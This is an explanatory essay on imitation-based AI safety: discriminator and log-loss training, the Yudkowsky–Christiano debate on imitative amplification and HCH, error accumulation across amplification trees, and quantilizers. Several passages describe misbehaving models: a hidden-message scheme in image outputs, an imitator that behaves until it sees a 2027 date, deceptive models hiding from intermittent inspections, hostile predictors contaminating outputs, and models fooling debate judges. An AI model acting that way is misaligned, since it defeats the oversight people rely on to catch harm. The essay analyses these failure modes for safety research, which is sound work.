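Meeting halfway can remove deviations caused by a difference in ability, if the distinguisher notices them and the human can find another way to do the task. It does not remove deviations that the distinguisher misses, because neither the imitator nor the human gets feedback that would lead them to change. For example, an imitator that plagiarised undetected would continue to plagiarise.

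Christiano still found the scheme reassuring. Only the human searches for actions based on their effects on the world, so a carefully engineered catastrophe seems much less likely. A human is also very unlikely to do anything catastrophic. If the distinguisher can recognise catastrophic consequences, it can therefore treat them as evidence that an action came from the imitator, and the system can reject any action that looks like the imitator's. This protection is weakest against harms that are hard to recognise, which is where it is most needed.

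The scheme also changes the person being copied. The safety argument began with a trusted human who behaves normally, but this human is trying to look like a machine, perhaps with the help of AI assistants. It is harmless for the human to give up stars in a game, but they would become a worse example to copy if they stopped double-checking their work because the imitator can't reproduce that habit.

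### Giving the distinguisher access to the imitator's internal states

Showing the distinguisher the imitator's internal states along with its output could make plagiarism easy to catch, but a human's answer comes without such states. The distinguisher could therefore identify the source just by checking whether they were there, and the imitator would learn nothing about how to improve. Damani and colleagues had a small version of this problem. Their model wrote out its reasoning before each bug fix and the human examples contained no reasoning, so the distinguisher received only the finished code.

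*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows how to give a distinguisher access to a program without revealing whether the outcomes it is judging are real or generated. In the paper's example, a medical board audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either real or generated from the program's predictions, and has to tell which. In more demanding versions of the test, it can also see the program's prediction for each patient, run the program on other patients, or read the program's code. The board has the same access in both cases, so the access doesn't reveal which kind of outcomes it received.

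Dwork and colleagues proved, under plausible assumptions about computational difficulty, that a program may have to be far more complex to pass the test if the board can run it freely or read its code. An equivalent test for the novel-writing system would let the distinguisher run the system many times on the same request. The distinguisher could then find out which books the system tends to copy and compare the novel in question with them, which might well catch the plagiarism.

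But the distinguisher would still not see how the system produced that particular novel. If the system is a language model, one could feed it the human's novel word by word and record its internal states, so that the distinguisher had states for both novels. That would not work for any reasoning or searching the system did beforehand, because the human's novel has no equivalent. Even where the states can be compared, the distinguisher has to be able to interpret them, and training would reward the system for changing them until the distinguisher could no longer use them to tell the novels apart.

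Guessing the source may also be a poor use of such access. An overseer who can see how the system works can ask directly whether an output is harmful, which is the aim of informed oversight. This doesn't require the human's answer to come with matching internal states.

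## Imitators trained to predict what the human did

A distinguisher can only penalise the deviations it detects. A developer can instead train an imitator to predict what the demonstrator did, by adjusting it to give more probability to the demonstrator's actual actions. This method does not judge the imitator's outputs. Developers pretrain language models this way. At each point in a text that a person wrote, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its score depends only on the probability it assigned to the token the writer used.

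### Scoring by log-probability

The standard score is the log loss, −ln Q(x), where x is what the human did and Q(x) is the probability that the imitator gave it. The loss is zero if the imitator gave x a probability of 100%, 0.69 nats if it gave 50%, and 4.6 nats if it gave 1%. The loss on a long answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

Unlike accuracy, this score does not favour a predictor that never objects. Suppose again that an overseer objects in 1% of rounds. A predictor that gives objections a 1% chance has an average loss of 0.056 nats per round, compared with 0.070 if it gives them a 0.1% chance and 0.081 if it gives them 5%. A predictor that gives objections zero probability has an infinite loss as soon as the overseer makes one.

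Even the best predictor here has some loss, because the overseer is unpredictable. In general, an imitator's average loss is the human's unpredictability, which no training can remove, plus the divergence KL(human‖imitator). The divergence is zero only for an exact copy of the human, so a perfect learner with unlimited data would become an exact copy.

### Why nobody has to recognise the harm

In the Arbital article that raises the hidden-message problem for adversarial training, Taylor noted that prediction avoids this problem. Taylor called the method "retrodiction" because the developer must be able to show in hindsight that the human's actual answer had a high probability.

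An imitator's probabilities add up to 1, so any probability it gives to bad outputs reduces what it can give to real human ones. Suppose that, in the system that hides encrypted messages in the lowest-order bits of its cat pictures, one bit pattern in a million carries a message. If half of the system's pictures carry messages, all the other patterns together get only the remaining half of the probability. Almost every human picture has one of those other patterns, so the system's loss is higher by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on nearly every human picture. If all its pictures carry messages, it gives nearly every human picture a probability of zero, and its loss is infinite. The loss increases even if the developer never decrypts the messages or suspects that they exist.

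This protection holds only if something other than the imitator draws the output at random from the distribution that was scored, as the software around a language model normally does. An imitator that could choose its own "random" picture could give perfect probabilities and still send messages through its choice.

The developer must also be able to calculate the probabilities. This is easy for a language model, but adversarially trained image generators usually give no explicit probabilities. According to *Flow-GAN* (2017), such generators make good pictures but seem to assign real pictures much lower probability than models trained on prediction do.

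Taylor listed two disadvantages. First, some behaviour may be easy to imitate but hard to predict. For example, a person might pick a secret phrase at random and publish a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble. An imitator can easily do the same, but it can't tell which strings are scrambled phrases, so it can't give them more probability than other strings. Second, the loss does not show how good an imitator is in absolute terms. A loss of 200 nats on a human's essay might be terrible or the best possible, because nobody knows how unpredictable the essay was.

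### What a small share of harmful outputs costs

Harmful outputs always raise the loss, but sometimes by very little. An imitator that copies the human perfectly except for a contamination rate ε has the distribution

Q(x) = (1−ε) P(x) + ε B(x),

where P is the human's distribution and B is the distribution of harmful outputs. For anything the human does, Q(x) is at least (1−ε)P(x), so

−ln Q(x) ≤ −ln P(x) − ln(1−ε).

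The excess loss is therefore at most −ln(1−ε) per human sample, or about ε when ε is small. If the human never produces the harmful outputs, the excess loss equals this bound. Each sample then multiplies the odds favouring an exact copy over this imitator by 1/(1−ε), so shifting the odds by a factor of 2.7 takes about 1/ε samples.

| Share of outputs that are harmful (ε) | Excess loss per human sample | Human samples needed for odds of 1,000 to 1 |
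|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 nats | 2 |
| 1% | 0.01 nats | about 690 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 nats | about 69,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 nats | about 6.9 million |

The top row follows an argument about image generators that *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) attributes to van den Oord and Dambre. A generator could output random pixels 99% of the time and score at most 4.6 nats per picture worse than a good one. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, the scores of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so nobody would notice a difference of 4.6. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) repeats the example and adds that such scores make it hard to diagnose how a generator is failing.

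By the table, two samples are enough to detect this generator, but only if the developer can compare it with an exact copy of the human. A developer who had such a copy would not need another imitator. In practice developers compare imperfect models, and one that sometimes sabotages its answers can score better than one that never does. Suppose one model never sabotages but loses 0.02 nats per answer through ordinary inaccuracy, while another is perfectly accurate except that it sabotages 1% of its answers, which adds 0.01 nats per answer to its loss. The second model scores better, and collecting more data will only make that ranking more certain.

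In the 2018 critique published by MIRI, Yudkowsky considered imperfect imitation an even bigger problem than the number of samples. He saw no obvious way to identify trustworthy predictors when all of them are inexact. Christiano thought this was another "tricky math problem" that could probably be solved.

Reviewing the imitator's outputs takes a similar number of samples. If a fraction ε of outputs is harmful, a reviewer must read about 3/ε outputs for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, or 3 million if one in a million is harmful. If the reviewer would recognise only one harmful output in ten, they must read 30 million. Review cannot find harm that the reviewer would never recognise, but log loss works just as well for that kind of harm.

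Reviewing outputs has some advantages. A reviewer who finds a harmful output knows what the problem is, whereas a slightly raised loss shows only that the imitator assigned some probability to the wrong outputs. Reading an output also usually takes less work than having the demonstrator do the task.

### Yudkowsky's estimate of 14 million samples

In the same critique, Yudkowsky considered a huge organisation of imitated people that solves a problem by sending about a quadrillion messages. Superintelligent predictors supply the messages, and some of them may be hostile. An attacker can corrupt the result by tampering with a billion messages, so a hostile predictor needs to contaminate only one in a million.

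To do this, it must take a millionth of the probability away from the messages that real people would send. A million comparisons with real people therefore shift the odds against it by a factor of only 2.7. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes ln 1,000, or about 6.9, times as many comparisons, or about 7 million. Each comparison in this example requires a person to think for a day, so 7 million would take about 19,000 years of human work.

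Yudkowsky then doubled the estimate, because some of a million predictors would gain an advantage through lucky guesses. Many details of human behaviour are as unpredictable as coin flips. A predictor that assigns all its probability to one outcome of each flip, and is right ten times in a row, gains a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, over one that gives each outcome 50%. If a million predictors spread their guesses across the possible sequences, about 1,000 will be right. The evidence against a hostile predictor with this advantage has to reach a million to 1 before the odds against it are 1,000 to 1. Since ln 1,000,000 is 13.8, this takes about 14 million samples. Yudkowsky was unsure of the figure and thought it might even apply to each bad predictor separately.

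### Christiano's reply

Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, however rare the contamination was. He gave no method in the reply, but an open problem he posed in Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* suggests what could reduce the number of samples needed.

In that problem, a predictor answers 100,000 questions a day, and a human has time to answer one of them. A day is bad if any prediction is unacceptable. Christiano assumes that on a bad day the predictor's expected loss over all the questions is at least 1 bit higher than a good-enough predictor's. Over all the human answers it ever learns from, its total loss can be at most 10 bits higher. If the developer picks the human's question at random, a bad day adds on average only 1/100,000 of a bit to that total, so there could be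 a million bad days before it reaches 10 bits.

The developer can do much better by asking the human about whichever question the plausible predictors disagree on most. If at least one predictor in 1,000 is good enough, this method allows at most 1,000 bad days. *Active learning for opaque predictors* uses the example of a system that gives equal weight to a correct account of its surroundings and to a hostile hypothesis. The two differ only in a few strategically chosen situations, which random checks would nearly always miss, but the first human answer in any of them rules out the hostile hypothesis.

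This works only if the developer can compare the predictors separately. Christiano did not know how to extend it to prediction algorithms in general, and Arbital's *Reliable prediction* notes that such guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of predictors or a class of linear predictors.

Careful choice of questions also helps most when a bad predictor goes badly wrong on a few of them. Yudkowsky's hostile predictor gives harmful messages a tiny probability in a great many places, so no single human answer provides more than about a millionth of a nat of information. Comparing the predictors on the message the system is about to send works better in that case. An honest predictor gives a harmful message almost no probability, so the system can hold the message back even if nobody yet knows which predictor is honest. Cohen and colleagues built their imitator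 on this principle.

A hostile predictor could also influence which questions reach the human. Yudkowsky ruled out letting an untrusted superintelligence come up with questions. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* warns that such a predictor might deliberately disagree about a "weird" question that does harm when put to a person. The scheme therefore considers only questions that arise anyway. Its author hoped that the number of human answers would grow roughly in proportion to the number of predictors.

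Even one human answer per bad predictor is too many if there are enough bad predictors. In a 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about Cohen and colleagues' imitator, one commenter described N predictors whose disagreements would require the human to answer all N questions. Another sketched a method that needs more human answers as the ratio of the hostile predictors' total initial weight to the honest predictor's rises. The first commenter thought there was a significant chance that this ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, since an honest model a trillion bits long might easily need 100 bits more than a hostile one. Michael Cohen expected the opposite, because a hostile predictor has to compute both what the human would do and when to deviate.

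Christiano had also become pessimistic about large pools by 2018, partly because a million predictors would probably not be enough. Running even a million separately would slow the system a millionfold, which both he and Yudkowsky considered unacceptable.

### What a small divergence guarantees

The contamination calculation also works in reverse. If a developer somehow knew that an imitator's excess loss was d nats per sample, then at most a fraction 1−e⁻ᵈ of its outputs (about d when d is small) could be things the human would never produce.

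The guarantee for deviations in general is much weaker. Pinsker's inequality gives the largest total variation distance that a given KL divergence allows:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 ).

For a divergence of one in a million, the limit is √0.0000005, or about 0.0007. The imitator's loss then guarantees that at most one output in a million is something the human would never do, but the imitator could still change the probability of some other event by 7 in 10,000, about 700 times as much.

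For example, suppose a human approves half of all borderline requests to skip a safety check, and the imitator approves 50.07% of them. The imitator predicts the human's approvals slightly better than an exact copy would and the refusals slightly worse. These effects almost cancel out, so the divergence is about a millionth of a nat. The divergence would be the same if the requests were about something trivial.

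The divergences add up over many independent outputs. The table describes an imitator with an excess loss of a millionth of a nat per output.

| Number of outputs | Total KL divergence | Chance of at least one harmful output if ε is one in a million | Pinsker's limit on total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 nats | 0.0001% | 0.0007 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 nats | 0.1% | 0.022 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 nat | 63% | 0.71 |

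Above 2 nats, Pinsker's limit is greater than 1, so it rules nothing out. A language model with an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token would reach that point after 200 tokens. The percentages also assume that people use the outputs without selecting among them. A system that searches for high-scoring outputs can make rare ones common.

### Situations missing from the test data

All these figures are averages over situations in which someone recorded what the human did. If a kind of situation makes up one in 1,000 of the test cases, the imitator's error rate there gets a thousandth of the weight in the average. If it never occurs in the test data, the errors there don't count at all, and more data from the same source won't help. For example, test data collected in 2025 would contain no genuine requests from 2027, so an imitator that copied its demonstrator perfectly until it saw a 2027 date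 could get a perfect score.

Christiano's open problem avoids this difficulty by assuming that every day's questions come from the same distribution. This assumption is often unrealistic for a system that acts in the world, because its own mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar situations.

Language models can have this problem whenever they write more than one token. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the human-written tokens before it, so its score does not depend on how it would continue after an odd word of its own. In use, it continues text that it wrote itself. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine tuning*, a post based on ideas by Ryan Greenblatt, argues that imitation has an advantage over auditing because people only need to avoid harmful failures, not recognise them, but that a system can lose this advantage once it is continuing its own text.

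The same gap affects Cohen and Hutter's argument that a capable imitator would not cause human extinction. No test data show what a person does with total control over humanity, so a low log loss cannot confirm that an imitator would copy people well in that position. Whether it would depends on how it generalises from what people did in more ordinary situations.

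## Imitative amplification: copying a human who consults copies of the model

A perfect copy of one person can do only what that person could do. Imitative amplification is meant to get past this limit while keeping human judgement at every step. Developers train a model to imitate a human who may consult copies of the model, then repeat the process with the improved model. It is one form of iterated amplification, Christiano's approach, which Yudkowsky criticised in 2018. In each round, the model learns to copy answers that may already contain errors from the round before, so an error rate that would be tolerable in a single imitator may be too high over repeated rounds.

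### How the rounds work

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

Suppose the question is whether a city should build a flood barrier. In round 1, a person answers alone because there is no model to consult, and the developer trains a model, M₁, to imitate such answers. In round 2, the person splits the question into ten smaller ones, such as how often the river floods and what a barrier would cost. Ten copies of M₁ answer them, the person writes a conclusion from the replies, and the developer trains M₂ to give such conclusions directly. In round 3, the person consults copies of M₂, each of which should answer about as well as a person with ten assistants. The work behind each answer grows with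 every round, while the person's own job stays small.

Christiano modeled this on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), its successor AlphaGo Zero was trained by alternating between searching ahead for better moves and teaching the network to find such moves without the search. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for months.

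Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who won, so every round of training a Go program has an outside check. Imitative amplification has only the opinions of the people and copies involved. If they agree on something wrong, no final score will reveal it. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers.

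### The ideal limit: a tree of humans

If every copy were perfect, the model would answer like a human who can consult another human, who can consult another, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he describes it as the best way so far to define a person's enlightened judgement precisely, though with plenty of problems. Hubinger notes that training would reach this limit only with infinite data, model size and training time. In any real version, a prediction of a person consults other predictions of that person, and each prediction can introduce errors.

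A commenter on Christiano's post objected that many different systems might satisfy the definition, some of them weird. For example, if the human passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its reply, any set of answers satisfies the definition, including harmful ones. Starting from a person who works alone avoids this extreme case, but a harmful answer can still survive from round to round if people pass on replies without checking them.

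Hubinger thinks there is a strong case that a perfect HCH would be safe, because it consists entirely of people, and developers can choose them and tell them not to do dangerous things such as running arbitrary programs. One critic replied that human society also consists entirely of people, and it frequently does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do.

Yudkowsky made a related objection. Suppose we train good people to operate the parts of a simple computer by following rules about symbols on paper. The program they run won't be good just because they are, since none of them understands it. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who follows rules to produce Chinese sentences without understanding the sentences. In the same way, a tree of well-meaning people could produce a harmful answer without any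 of them noticing, even if every copy is exact.

### The X-and-only-X problem

Yudkowsky was nevertheless excited by the idea of copying humans exactly, because it would remove what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is easy to check that an output does X but hard to check that it does nothing else, as with the cube-solver that sends hidden phone signals. A team that only wants X can train directly on the test for X, but must solve new problems first if it also wants to exclude every hidden Y. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a careful project.

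Yudkowsky then asked how quickly the protection that exact imitation offers disappears as the copy becomes less exact, and argued that the speed depends on the kind of inexactness.

If "close" means that the outputs differ only slightly on some numerical scale, Yudkowsky expected the protection to disappear very fast against a clever adversary. For example, two programs of 100,000 characters can differ by a single character that opens a security hole.

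Yudkowsky considers a copy of Christiano that is 5 IQ points duller fairly safe, but only if we know for sure that the copy differs in no other way. This is hard to establish from outputs alone, since a duller copy and a copy that sometimes pretends to be duller could give the same answers. A duller copy might also miss a danger that the real Christiano would have caught, which matters in a scheme where people check the work of copies.

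If an imitator only passes for human under inspection, imitation doesn't protect against dangerous properties that humans can't detect, and there are many of these. For the same reason, Yudkowsky rejected the idea of making an untrusted superintelligence safe by having people inspect its outputs.

### Why exact imitation may require superhuman ability

Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is generally harder than outperforming them. Building a Go program that would beat the historical master Shūsaku is easier than building one whose play scholars couldn't tell from his. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because that requires all the calculator's abilities in addition to the person's own. A system that imitated people perfectly would therefore probably be smarter than any of them.

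A system capable of exact imitation is already powerful enough to be dangerous, so developers need some other reason to trust it before using it. A less powerful system will imitate less exactly and may lose the safety that imitation was meant to provide. The task also gets harder with each round, since the system must learn to imitate a person with many assistants, not just a person alone.

Yudkowsky said the scheme would become interesting if imperfect copies reliably kept the goodness of the people they copied, and if imperfect copies of whole groups of such copies kept it too. Developers would also need a way to trust the imitators without millions of human samples.

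### Christiano's replies

Christiano thought perfect imitation implausible but replied that the approach did not depend on it, or on the assumption that a system made of aligned parts must itself be aligned. In Christiano's view, dangerous behaviour comes from specific pressures in how people build and train a system. For example, rewarding a system for X may produce one that also pursues Y. The plan was to start with weak agents that don't pursue harmful goals, combine them to increase capability without creating such goals, and repeat. Imperfect imitations would make mistakes "all over the place" and might not be competent enough to be useful, but being less clever would not make them act against people.

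Christiano hoped to secure this with informed oversight and training for the worst case. Informed oversight means giving an overseer enough insight into a system's reasoning to tell whether an action has hidden bad effects. The overseer should be smarter than the system it oversees. Christiano hoped amplification would provide such an overseer, since a person with many copies of the current model should understand more than the next model does alone. The overseen system might provide the needed insight by sharing its parameters with a model that explains its actions.

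In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Christiano described the choice people face without such insight. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up many things their AI could do.

A smarter overseer is not enough by itself. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent that solves a Sudoku puzzle and submits only part of its solution. The overseer can also solve the puzzle, but may find a different solution and so can't tell whether the submitted part can be completed. The agent can settle this by revealing the rest. Hidden messages in cat pictures are harder to deal with, because someone who knows how to read a message can prove that it is there, but there is no short proof that a picture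 contains none. Letting the overseer see the agent's reasoning might solve both problems, but only if the overseer understands how the agent works.

Imitation makes the overseer's job easier during training, because nobody has to judge the imitator's outputs. But people who test the imitator on inputs its training did not cover still need to recognise bad behaviour.

Training for the worst case aims to prevent such failures. Christiano listed three ways to go about it:

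- **Adversarial training** searches for inputs on which the model fails, then trains the model on them. Christiano warned that some failures may take far longer to find than others. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years, yet the world might present the model with the 30th at any time.
- **Verification** tries to prove that no input makes the model behave badly. This requires a precise definition of bad behaviour, which nobody has.
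- **Transparency** means looking inside the model. Christiano argued that a model only becomes intelligent through training, so any part clever enough to work against people must have been doing something on the training data, where an overseer might spot it.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested the adversarial method on a classifier that blocks story continuations in which someone gets hurt. The researchers gave people a tool to help them find injuries that the classifier missed, then trained the classifier on the examples they found. This increased the time people needed to find a new failure with the tool from 13 to 26 minutes. That is a real improvement but far from a guarantee, especially since injuries in a story are much easier to recognise than subtle sabotage.

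Unnoticed errors are a particular problem for transparency. Christiano cautioned that if developers repeatedly train a model against the failures they can see, they might remove only the failures they understand. It would be better to treat a single potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

These replies weaken Yudkowsky's argument from inexactness, because the safety of the scheme no longer depends on how closely a copy resembles a person. But the scheme then loses the main advantage of exact imitation, which is that it excludes harmful behaviour even if nobody can recognise it. Yudkowsky still thought that an AI able to imitate even people of below-average intelligence faithfully enough to be useful would be smart enough to do things without its overseers noticing. Christiano wrote that a convincing argument that informed oversight or reliability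 is impossible would largely show that the approach was doomed.

### Hubinger's two versions

Hubinger turned these safeguards into two complete proposals. In imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, Amp(M) inspects M each time M's imitation target changes. The human and the copies use transparency tools and adversarial inputs to look for deception and other catastrophic behaviour. This can reveal faults that barely affect the imitation score, or that appear only in situations missing from the data.

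The overseer in this version is always at least as strong as the procedures M has learned to copy. However, M might become stronger than those procedures by finding a more efficient way to do the same work, and deception may be easier to hide than to detect. A model that becomes deceptive between inspections might also learn to hide this before the next one. Hubinger therefore suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule out deception, such as "myopia". A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the output's consequences.

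Hubinger's other version uses relaxed adversarial training, in which M is trained both to imitate Amp(M) and to reduce the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M), as overseer, assigns to it. If this works, it steers M away from deception from the start, so nobody has to detect a model that is already deceptive.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger's earlier post on the method, is about models that perform well on the training data but behave unacceptably on some other input. The training is "relaxed" because the overseer does not have to produce that input. The imitator described earlier copies its demonstrator perfectly until it sees a 2027 date. Even without a genuine request from 2027, an overseer who can look inside the model might see that it treats such dates differently and estimate how badly it would behave.

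Training M on the overseer's verdict might teach it to satisfy the overseer without becoming safe, because training would favour models whose inner workings look harmless, including any whose faults the overseer cannot see. Intermittent oversight puts less of this pressure on M because it doesn't train on the verdict, although some pressure returns if developers keep retraining until a model passes. Developers could combine the two versions and keep some inspection tools out of training.

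### How errors accumulate

Suppose that a person splits a question into ten sub-questions, that the people who receive those split each into ten more, and that this happens at three levels. The tree then contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 calls. If each call has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer somewhere in the tree is

1 − 0.9999¹¹¹¹ ≈ 10.5%.

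Training the model to give the final answer directly removes the calls to copies of the model, but the risk of a harmful answer remains. M₁ imitates a person working alone and gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times. M₂ imitates a person who relies on ten answers from M₁, and adds its own copying error. The table shows the case where each harmful reply goes unnoticed and spoils the answer that uses it.

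| Training round | Calls in the equivalent tree | Chance that the model's answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 11 | 0.11% |
| 3 | 111 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1,111 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 11,111 | 67% |

The imitation score would not show this growth. In round 4 the score compares M₄ with a person who consults M₃, and about 10% of that person's answers are already harmful because of M₃'s bad replies. A perfect copy of that person would reproduce those harmful answers and have no excess loss. To see the problem, a developer would have to compare M₄ with people whose assistants are known to be sound.

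The table is pessimistic because it assumes that nobody notices harmful replies. If the person who receives a harmful reply catches it half of the time, at every level, the chance that the final answer in the three-level tree is harmful falls to about 1.6%. At a catch rate of 90%, it falls to 0.04%. With ten sub-questions per person, a 90% catch rate also means that each added level adds as much risk as the level above it. At lower catch rates, each added level adds more. People never catch errors they can't recognise, so the table is about right for those errors.

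### Shared causes and cross-checks

Errors in the tree may not be independent, because every call goes to a copy of the same model. In the extreme case, one cause, such as a particular date, makes all the copies fail together. If this happens for one tree in 10,000, the chance of any harmful answer is only 0.01%, but then all 1,111 answers are harmful and no copy is left to flag the errors. The average number of harmful answers per tree is still 0.11.

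A failure might also spread through the tree. People who worked on the scheme worried that a misleading argument or a threat could corrupt one person or copy and then be passed on to others.

A developer can avoid assuming that errors are independent by requiring a much lower error rate. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that a reasoning procedure of at most L steps succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the chance of error at each step is at most δ/L, however the steps affect one another. By the same reasoning, keeping the risk for 1,111 calls below 1% requires an error rate of about 1 in 111,000 per call. To confirm that rate, reviewers would have to check more than 330,000 outputs and recognise every harmful one.

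Cross-checking takes fewer calls when errors are independent. If three copies answer each question and the majority decides, a harmful answer gets through only when at least two of the three are harmful. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this happens about three times in 100 million. The risk for the whole tree falls from 10.5% to about 0.003%, but the tree needs three times as many calls. John von Neumann used the same idea in 1952 to prove that circuits of three-input majority gates can compute reliably if the gates malfunction independently and rarely enough, as Yang (2024) recounts in *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation*. His construction requires each gate's chance of malfunctioning to be below one in six.

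Christiano proposed a similar method in 2016 under the name "reliability amplification". Three agents discuss a problem and each propose an action, then vote on which proposals they approve of. Christiano thought that without something of this kind, cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach, but listed several ways in which it is harder than checking a circuit:

- Questions may have many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agents behind the good answers can't recognise each other's as good, voting will never reduce the failure rate below 1%.
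- A hostile agent that is much smarter than the other two may win the argument. Even if it loses, it may be able to tip the choice between their proposals towards one with a flaw that they can't see.
- Discussion leaves each agent less time to think about the problem, so the group may be more reliable but less capable.

Voting also makes errors more likely on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If each copy has a 70% chance of giving the same harmful answer to a question, a majority vote of three copies gives that answer 78% of the time. One reader of Christiano's proposal raised this problem, and Christiano treated it as a separate task, "security amplification", which aims to make harmful inputs harder to find.

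The same limit applies when people or models check answers without producing their own. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) shows that the majority vote of N independent checks has an error rate of at most e^(−N/18), so about 250 checks reduce it below one in a million. But an error here means a majority vote that differs from what the checker tends to decide. If the checker tends to accept a certain kind of sabotage, the majority of 250 checks will accept it almost every time.

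*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often a human carries out the check wrongly. More careful people can lower only the second rate. For errors that nobody can see, the first rate is the one that matters, and lowering it takes a different kind of check, such as one that examines the model's reasoning.

The number of errors that remain after repeated correction depends on a similar balance. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) analyses models that revise their own answers and then learn from the revisions. If each revision fixes a fraction f of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction b of the right ones, accuracy approaches f/(f + b), wherever it started. With f at 50% and b at 1%, accuracy approaches 98%. If the errors are so hard to see that f is also 1%, accuracy approaches 50%, and a model that starts at 95% will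 get steadily worse.

### Work on the scheme in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still often cite iterated amplification but have done little to test it in its original form. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among techniques that nobody has yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Iterated amplification is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that may outperform them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

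Informed oversight has fared better than imitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a goal of "amplified oversight", meaning feedback as good as a human would give if they understood all the system's reasons for an output and could think about it without limit. In one method, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge, whose feedback then trains the model. The model can therefore gain by fooling the judge, and preventing this depends on the other copy noticing and explaining the flaw. Christiano and Ought, a research organisation, had earlier made a similar move from imitating the amplified human to seeking that human's approval. Hubinger thinks seeking approval gives the model more reason to deceive than imitation does.

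Other groups have changed how tasks are divided. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that people will struggle to break complex tasks into parts, and proposes training a stronger AI to do it, so that a human-level AI can judge each part. This may make the method more practical, but it gives the model control over which questions anyone asks, and a harmful plan could pass if each part looks harmless. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) is for tasks that don't divide easily. Each expert only rules out answers within their own field, and the system learns from many of these partial judgements.

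The loop of amplifying and copying could also be used to make models more capable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests letting a language model reason at length, training a new model to reach the same answers without the reasoning, and repeating. This version has no human demonstrator, so the argument that a copy is as safe as the person it copies does not apply.

One 2025 proposal remains closer to the original. A person repeatedly consults a slightly smarter adviser, and an imitator then learns to do what the two do together. Its author relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation learning is probably existentially safe. A critic objected that imitation captures a person at one moment but not how they learn over months and years, so each round of copying would lose much of the ability that made the person useful. Adding a separate learning method might restore that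 ability, but the system would no longer be a pure imitator. The critic compared it to a Pac-Man player that learns from people who are kind to the ghosts, but would soon stop being kind once it trained to maximise its score. The author replied that a good enough imitator of humans would also imitate how they learn.

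## Quantilizing relative to a human policy

Quantilizing makes an imitator more capable by searching among the actions that the person it copies might take anyway, whereas imitative amplification gives that person more help. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed quantilizing in 2015 for systems whose designers can't fully describe what they want. The method has a proven limit on expected harm, even harm that nobody could recognise, but the proof assumes a trusted distribution of actions. If that distribution is a learned copy of a human, the search can make the copy's unnoticed errors much more common.

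An older idea, satisficing, has a system accept any plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would be good enough. A quantilizer therefore uses ordinary human behaviour as its standard of moderation.

### How a quantilizer chooses

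A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. If P is the base distribution and R is the quantilizer's, then

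R(a) = P(a) / q

for each action a that it keeps, and zero for the rest. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over.

MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market but might cause a crash. With q at 0.01 and a human trader as the base, the system chooses at random from the best-scoring 1% of what the trader might do. At q = 1, it imitates the trader. As q approaches zero, it always chooses the highest-scoring action the trader would ever take.

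The fraction q is a fraction of the base distribution's probability, not of the number of distinct actions. A commenter on *Explained simply: quantilizers* asked whether a superintelligence could fill the list with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan. This would help it only if the base distribution gave those variations more probability in total.

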